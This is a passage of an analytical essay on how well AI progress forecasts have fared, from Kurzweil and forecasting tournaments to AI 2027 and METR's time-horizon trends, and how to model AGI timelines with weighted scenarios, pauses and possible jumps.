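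Kurzweil's predictions scored much higher when he graded them himself than when others did. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as a case study. In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 127, or 86 percent, as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong rated about 42 percent of the book's predictions for the same year true or weakly true. When volunteers assessed its predictions for 2019, they accepted only about a quarter and judged more than half plainly false. Kurzweil was often right about the direction but too early about the date, and some of the failed predictions have since come true a few years late. For instance, he wrote that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with automated companions,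 which became common after 2022.

Most of this record covers older predictions, and newer ones shouldn't be judged by it. A 2012 prediction that AI was 15 to 25 years away meant a date between 2027 and 2037, so it hasn't failed yet.

### Forecasters who expected too little

In recent years forecasters have more often erred in the other direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the participants did on the 38 of 172 questions that had come due by mid-2025.

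| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

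On the Olympiad result alone, a forecast of 2.3 percent has a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6 percent has 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. But the four failures aren't independent, because the same advance in language models lay behind all four results. Anyone who didn't foresee that advance would have been wrong about all of them.

The forecasters expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't simply biased against change. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

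Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Individual forecasters didn't beat simple rules that predicted no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule can therefore score very well on average and still be useless for the few questions where something does change.

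*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that the Institute's panellists expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 when surveyed in April and May 2026 than they had the previous summer. The Institute also wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

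People who already expected fast progress made better forecasts over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
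| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

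A forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate for most of these lines, though it would have been the best forecast for the last one. The revenue error looks larger than it was because the starting figure for OpenAI was several months old. Epoch AI calculates that, with current figures, forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted about $19 billion, which is still far too low.

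Faulty problems in SWE-bench may partly explain why the forecast scores were too high. Epoch AI put the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10 percent and doubted that faulty questions had held scores down. But in February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about a sixth of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer might have scored below 88 percent.

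In this survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate in predicting a year of benchmark scores. This makes sense because two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree on whether high scores mean that machines are close to replacing researchers.

Detailed models have also underestimated progress. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would become transformative by combining forecasts of spending, the price of computing and improvements in algorithms. According to a later assessment by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and prices but assumed that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at the first rate and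 243-fold at the second. This error alone was enough to make the model's date years too late. Cotra had based her rate mainly on a study of one fairly easy image-recognition task, and had named it as the input she was least sure of.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* has been checked more than most predictions, partly because its authors graded themselves. The scenario wasn't quite a forecast. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wanted it to be as plausible as it could be with so much detail, and that its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for it because it didn't give a probability for each event.

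*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, divides the actual progress on each quantity by the progress the group had predicted in its AI 2027 scenario. The group had expected the best SWE-bench score to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. Across categories, progress averaged about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure the group later raised to about 75 percent.

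The result depends on several choices. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, and a plain average of all fifteen gives 75 percent even on the original data. METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, judged the SWE-bench prediction more favorably. It reported a score of 80 percent for the same model in August, and counted an 82 percent score from late September as remarkably close. The authors may have graded themselves too harshly on how much AI speeds up research. They said that a METR experiment, published after the scenario, had made them lower their estimate of the starting point.

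A more basic problem is that anyone who measures pace is already assuming the scenario's sequence of events. If events move at 65 percent of the predicted speed, the scenario's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, shifts from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 30 percent it comes later still, but it happens eventually at any speed above zero, so even a low score can't count as evidence against the endpoint. Someone who expects progress to level off before AI can take over research would need a different test, such as a specific level of ability that machines should fail to reach by a given date.

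The AI Futures Project has continued to revise its dates, which moved later during 2025. In August 2026 it reported slightly shorter timelines. Its 10 November update was headed "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Many others shortened their timelines that month, after METR staff reported from inside Anthropic. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also complained that people were making changes they should have made months earlier. A forecaster who expects next month's evidence to raise her estimate should raise it today, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that she reacts too slowly. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later, which is a better sign but doesn't show that its forecasts are accurate.

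Other scorecards have similar limits. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48 percent hit rate can't be judged because the forecasts had no probabilities attached. It would be excellent for forecasts given even odds, and poor for forecasts made with certainty. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and finds three predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to judge.

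Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 precisely enough to check, and gives it about a 6 percent chance of coming true. That forecast will receive a Brier score of 0.004 if the prediction fails and 0.88 if it comes true, where lower is better.

If hundreds of people publish forecasts, a few will do well by chance, and readers will hear mostly about those few. Kokotajlo became known for a 2021 forecast that anticipated much of the following years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, said the team had "no illusions that we’ll get as lucky as last time".

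### What a track record can't settle

Very few long-range forecasts with probabilities have come due, because hardly anyone made them thirty years ago. If forecasters made 100 predictions today about events twenty years away, most could not be scored until then. The results would be less informative than those of 100 independent tests, because one war or discovery could change many of them at once.

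Short-range accuracy is a doubtful substitute for a long-range track record. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100. Accurate forecasters held the whole range of views, so we can't decide which long-range view to adopt by picking the most accurate forecasters.

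The first arrival of AGI would also happen only once, so it has no frequency to compare with a forecast. A meteorologist can group a rainy day with thousands of similar days, even though each is unique. For AGI, one can at best group a person's 10 percent forecasts on many subjects and check whether about a tenth come true. If they do, that is some reason to trust her 10 percent forecast for AGI, provided she judges it in the same way as the others. Tetlock's hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own fields, which is a reason to doubt that people always judge different questions in the same way.

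The tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, so the result depends on his judgement as well as on the machines. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. If he does affirm it, they will score 0.98 and 0.83. If he doesn't, they will score 0.0001 and 0.0081, a difference too small to show which group understood the technology better.

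## How to ask and model the question without assuming the destination

The question "When will AGI arrive?" can only be answered with a date. Anyone who gives one accepts that AGI will arrive and that its arrival will be a single event. Someone who doubts this can only name a date so distant that it means "never". Doubters can state their view if the question is "What is the chance that a machine will pass these tests by the end of 2040?", because 2 percent is as acceptable an answer as 90.

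### What the wording does to the answers

AI Impacts measured the effect of wording in its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later, but it was 69 years later. The occupation question followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made people think of obstacles they would otherwise have overlooked.

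The surveys also asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, and others for the chance by a given year. The second group's answers tended to imply later dates. Both groups were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the published dates don't account for the possibility of a war or a long pause.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen if it did. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert answered 80 percent and 2050, and the median superforecaster answered 80 percent and 2047. The summary "Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 80 percent. Because 2050 is the midpoint only if the event happens, the overall chance by then is half of 80 percent,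 or 40 percent, and it doesn't reach 50 percent until about 2057. These figures are approximate because the two medians needn't describe the same person.

This survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But a footnote to the same article describes a system that beats the top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. That requires better performance, though possibly on a narrower range of tasks, so it isn't clear which system the 2050 date refers to.

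The forecast is also partly a prediction of the panel's judgement, because its members might disagree for years about a machine that already met the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report on the panel's first results because of an error involving a question that asked people to predict the panel's later judgement. Such questions are easy to misread, because panellists who all expect a quarter of the panel to call progress "rapid" don't necessarily see a 25 percent chance of rapid progress.

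The forecasting site Metaculus has two AGI questions with different definitions. In late July 2026, it listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker definition includes a mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger one also requires the system to assemble a model car from instructions, so much of the four-year gap may reflect how long forecasters expect it to take for robots to handle objects well enough.

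### AGI as a goal and as a milestone

People have proposed many other tests for AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. A program that could only prove new theorems would fail both tests.

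*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) argues that the field should give up AGI as its guiding goal and pursue many specific scientific, engineering and social goals instead. It describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, including an illusion of consensus, in which people who mean different things by the term believe they are working towards the same thing. If the field must have one unifying goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings. That may be a better purpose, but it is even harder to predict when it will be achieved than when AGI will be, so a forecaster would do better to use the specific goals.

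In *AGI is not a milestone*, on their blog AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if AGI were as momentous as people say, it should be obvious when somebody has built it, just as nobody had to debate whether the first nuclear explosion had happened. They think AGI will bring no sudden change in AI systems or their effects, because businesses will still need time to adapt. They also say a company's announcement of AGI is "not an actionable event".

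But an announcement can matter if people have agreed to act on it. In *Why there is no AGI*, the newsletter writer natlikethat reports that Microsoft's original contract with OpenAI let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring AGI, and that the companies replaced this clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. So an AGI declaration could once have been worth billions of dollars, but the companies eventually preferred a date that nobody could dispute.

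The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a rough threshold helps people prepare. Anthropic has set one at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans, by then, to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. Similarly, a town chooses a river level at which to evacuate, even though the water is hardly more dangerous there than a centimetre lower.

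But people can still disagree about whether they have reached the line. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. If the true figure is 1.9 times, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, just short of the line. At the top of the range, the same calculation gives 2.6, well past it. A company that wants to be ready in time should therefore act when the top of the range first reaches the line.

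A dispute in September 2026 was about a threshold with a much more exact score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the test came out in March, the best AI model scored half a percent. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages what it can remember. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used memory features OpenAI had designed.

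OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web headlined its report *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Both scores are legitimate for different purposes. The standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies' models, while a customer who buys the model together with OpenAI's memory features cares more about what the combination can do. A forecaster who had asked "Will an AI system score 90 percent by the end of 2026?" would have got both a yes and a no on the same day, depending on which harness was used.

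Choosing a harness wouldn't have settled whether Astra was AGI either. According to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026), the foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it was. People had agreed on how to count solved games, but not on what solving them would mean. The rise from half a percent to 62.7 percent in six months is remarkable under any definition of AGI.

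### A procedure

A forecaster can avoid building in a destination by working through seven steps:

1. Choose a quantity that people can measure, and say who will measure it, how and when.
2. Name the causes that drive it, and what would stop them.
3. Fit several curves, including one with a ceiling and one that speeds up without limit.
4. Test the curves on data that they were not fitted to.
5. Keep some probability for "not by then" and some for "never".
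6. Make separate forecasts for different policies.
7. Write down in advance which results would change the forecast, and by how much.

METR's 50 percent time horizon is a good quantity for trying this out, because it has a published method and several years of data. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For a task that takes a skilled person *t* hours, METR models the chance that an AI succeeds as

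1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, the AI completes 80 percent of three-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can work alone for eight hours or do a professional's daily job. The tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares the AI with somebody new to the project. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, one of its main authors at METR wrote that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

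### What drives the horizon, and what could stop it

Companies improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the ones it gets right. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. If most long tasks are similarly hard to check, growth in the horizon could slow.

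In November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings are a specific reason to take the possibility of a plateau seriously, although one set of results can't show that judgement will remain a weakness.

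AI helps to build better AI, which could make doubling times shrink. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck ahead. But readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

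In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people drew from this assessment. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. For that to happen, better AI has to provide more research labour, the labour has to produce more research even if the supply of chips stays fixed, and the research has to lead to better AI. The doubling of speed shows that a shortage of chips hasn't stopped the process yet, though one still could. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano are more sceptical. They found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

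### Three doubling times and one end date

Suppose we want to forecast the highest 50 percent horizon of any public model at the end of 2027. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. It also reports three doubling times, each for a different period of data. The end of 2027 is 767 days after the release, so a doubling time of *d* days gives a horizon of 320 × 2^(767/*d*) minutes.

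| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2,150 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 310 hours |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 80 hours |

All three calculations use the same equation and start from the same model, but their results range from two working weeks to more than a working year. The choice of period alone accounts for this 27-fold difference.

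The starting value matters less. Its 95 percent interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, about a fourfold range. METR later corrected a mistake in its method, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the corrected figure at about 4.9 hours. Using that figure lowers all three results by about 8 percent.

There are reasons to prefer one period to another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the time people need to do it. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later,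 had one of an hour. Much of that gain was in the range where difficulty barely rises, so the 89-day figure probably makes progress look faster than it was.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 are both past the easy stretch. The time horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in the nine months between them, doubling about every 113 days. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this suggests the slowest of the three doubling times is now out of date.

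ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on METR's estimates of human working time. A systematic error in those estimates could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Doubling every human time would double every horizon without changing how fast they grow. Even a 10 percent change in doubling time still matters over two years. Doubling times of 118 and 144 days, 10 percent either side of 131, lead to horizons of about 490 and 210 hours.

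### Testing the curves on a later model

The January doubling times are based on models released up to November 2025, so later models can test them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, about 73 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's corrected horizon of 4.9 hours, the three trends predicted horizons of 8.7, 7.2 and 6.3 hours for Opus 4.6. METR measured 12 hours, which seems to favour the fastest trend.

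The measurement is less decisive than it looks. In its March 2026 analysis of modelling assumptions, METR recalculated the horizon without the publicly available tasks, and it fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost exactly on the 131-day trend. The difference came mainly from a few machine-learning problems that Opus 4.6 solved unusually well. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on them, and METR suspects the result just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

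The formula can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula assigns almost no probability to failures on very easy tasks, so the few real failures had flattened the fitted curve, which then reached 50 percent at a longer task length.

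METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves in 2025, and the exponential fitted best by far. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. A forecaster still has to allow for a ceiling and choose its height on other grounds.

The early data can't rule out a shrinking doubling time either. If the first doubling takes 131 days and the second takes 10 percent less, the second ends only 13 days earlier than it would with a constant doubling time.

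### Putting weights on the cases

A forecast therefore needs at least two cases besides the three trends. In the plateau case, the horizon follows the 131-day trend until it reaches 40 hours, a limit I have assumed, then stops growing because companies can't find enough checkable long tasks for training. In the shrinking case, the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The horizon is then about 1,780 hours at the end of 2027, and the equation gives an infinite horizon in June 2029. If the first doubling took 89 days instead, the horizon at the end of 2027 would be nearly three million hours, so a forecaster who uses such a curve should show how much the result changes with the first doubling time.

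We can now ask for the chance that the horizon reaches 167 hours, about one working month. Suppose that in each case the true result typically misses the curve by a factor of two in either direction. The chance is then over 99 percent for the 89-day trend and the shrinking case, 81 percent for the 131-day trend, 14 percent for the 196-day trend and 2 percent for the plateau. The overall forecast depends on how much weight each case gets. Here are the weights that three imaginary forecasters might choose:

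| Case | Sceptic | Moderate | Believer in acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89-day trend | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 131-day trend | 20% | 35% | 25% |
| 196-day trend | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| Plateau at 40 hours | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| Shrinking doubling time | 5% | 15% | 35% |
| **Chance of at least 167 hours** | 32% | 62% | 86% |
| **Chance of at least 1,000 hours** | 9% | 27% | 55% |

All three forecasters use the same measurements and arithmetic, but their forecasts range from 32 to 86 percent. Publishing the weights lets a critic say exactly which ones they dispute. The critic might argue, for example, that the sceptic gives too much weight to a trend that includes GPT-2, a model from 2019.

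The moderate forecaster would mislead people by publishing only an average horizon. The weighted average of the five cases is about 720 hours, but most of that comes from the two fastest cases, which together have only 30 percent of the weight.

The plateau case also limits forecasts for later dates. In the other four cases the horizon eventually reaches 167 hours, so the moderate forecaster's probability will be close to 85 percent by 2040. It can't go higher, because she gives a 15 percent probability to the horizon never reaching 167 hours. Without a plateau case, her probability would approach 100 percent for later and later dates.

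### Policies, and what would change the forecast

These numbers depend on the companies continuing to improve their models. If every leading company stopped doing so for 180 days, the 131-day trend would reach 120 hours at the end of 2027 instead of 310. Applying the same delay to every case lowers the probability the moderate forecaster gives to reaching 167 hours from 62 to 37 percent. If she thinks there is a 20 percent chance of such a pause, her overall forecast is 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 37, or 57 percent. A government deciding whether to call for a pause needs the separate forecasts of 62 and 37 percent, because the combined forecast depends partly on its own decision.

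Forecasters have begun to ask conditional questions of this kind. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect to happen in several hypothetical scenarios. METR also limited its risk assessment of the model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the next six months "absent a trend break". That condition is as weak as "if progress continues" unless people agree beforehand on what counts as a break.

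The moderate forecaster can write down today what she would conclude from a measurement at the end of June 2027. By then, the three trends would put the horizon at about 510, 117 and 42 hours, the plateau at 40, and the shrinking case at 259. A measured horizon of 60 hours would be very surprising in the two fastest cases (510 and 259 hours). Their combined weight should then fall from 30 percent to about 3, and the plateau's should rise from 15 to about 23, by the same rule used to revise trust after a missed date. If she doesn't accept those revisions now, she should change her current weights before the result comes in.

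### When the yardstick runs out

METR may not be able to measure the result. In early 2026 it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. It expected 31 of them to take people eight hours or more, but people had completed and timed only 5 of those. In a progress report that February, METR called the set nearly saturated. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and even the plateau case is far above 16 hours.

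The longer tasks that METR added in November help, but changing the set of tasks can change a model's measured horizon even when the model stays the same. When METR expanded its earlier set from 170 tasks to 228, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and that of GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. So a forecast for the end of 2027 has to specify the set of tasks and what happens if METR has replaced it by then. One option is to use the new set only if METR has also re-measured the starting model on it.

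A horizon on test tasks may also differ greatly from what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the two using data from inside AI companies. He finds that AI could handle research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 percent success. Horizons estimated from general test scores were 41 and 33 times as long. He argues that the gap is growing.

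OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 makes progress look faster. It estimates that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to these figures gives a 50 percent horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months. But the 80 percent horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. Estimating a horizon from two groups of tasks is crude, especially at 80 percent, which is far above the success rate in either group. Still, the calculation shows how Naam can see little progress where others see a great deal, since agents were completing many more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

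Someone who wants to know when companies can leave research to AI should therefore forecast reliability on real tasks, even though the data series is short and comes from OpenAI. METR's time horizon is better for comparing models from different companies.

### Do smooth curves hide sudden changes?

A critic could object that careful attention to curves misses the changes that matter most. Chemists had spent centuries making explosives a few times more powerful than gunpowder. In 1945 physicists set off bombs in which one kilogram of split uranium or plutonium released as much energy as more than 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Nobody could have predicted that by extending a curve of explosive power, and anyone who refused to consider a decisive new weapon would have been badly wrong.

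AI forecasts have also missed jumps. *Think Fast*, an earlier study, measured how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, years earlier than predicted. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even the low end of its wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028.

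The objection is right about forecasts that use only one smooth curve. But physicists who took atomic bombs seriously before 1945 had a mechanism to study. They knew that a splitting nucleus releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei, and they could calculate roughly how much uranium a bomb would need. A forecaster can treat a jump in AI the same way, by naming what would cause it and estimating how likely it is. For example, a new training method might let models learn from tasks that no computer can score, or a machine might learn to plan so well that the length of a task stopped mattering.

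Suppose the moderate forecaster gives a 5 percent chance to a jump of this kind before the end of 2027, one that would take the horizon past any length we might ask about. Her chance of at least 167 hours, about a working month, rises only from 62 to 64 percent. But her chance of at least 10,000 hours, about five working years, rises from 0.3 to 5.3 percent, and nearly all of that comes from the jump. Anyone who cares mainly about extreme outcomes should therefore spend most of their time estimating the chance of a jump, which can't be derived from a doubling time.

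The possibility of a jump also affects planning. Zvi thinks a plan is inadequate if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it assumes it will and has no fallback in case it arrives later. A company could secure its models against theft now, which would be worthwhile in every case in the table. It could then wait for the mid-2027 measurement before doing anything that only makes sense if the fastest curve is right.
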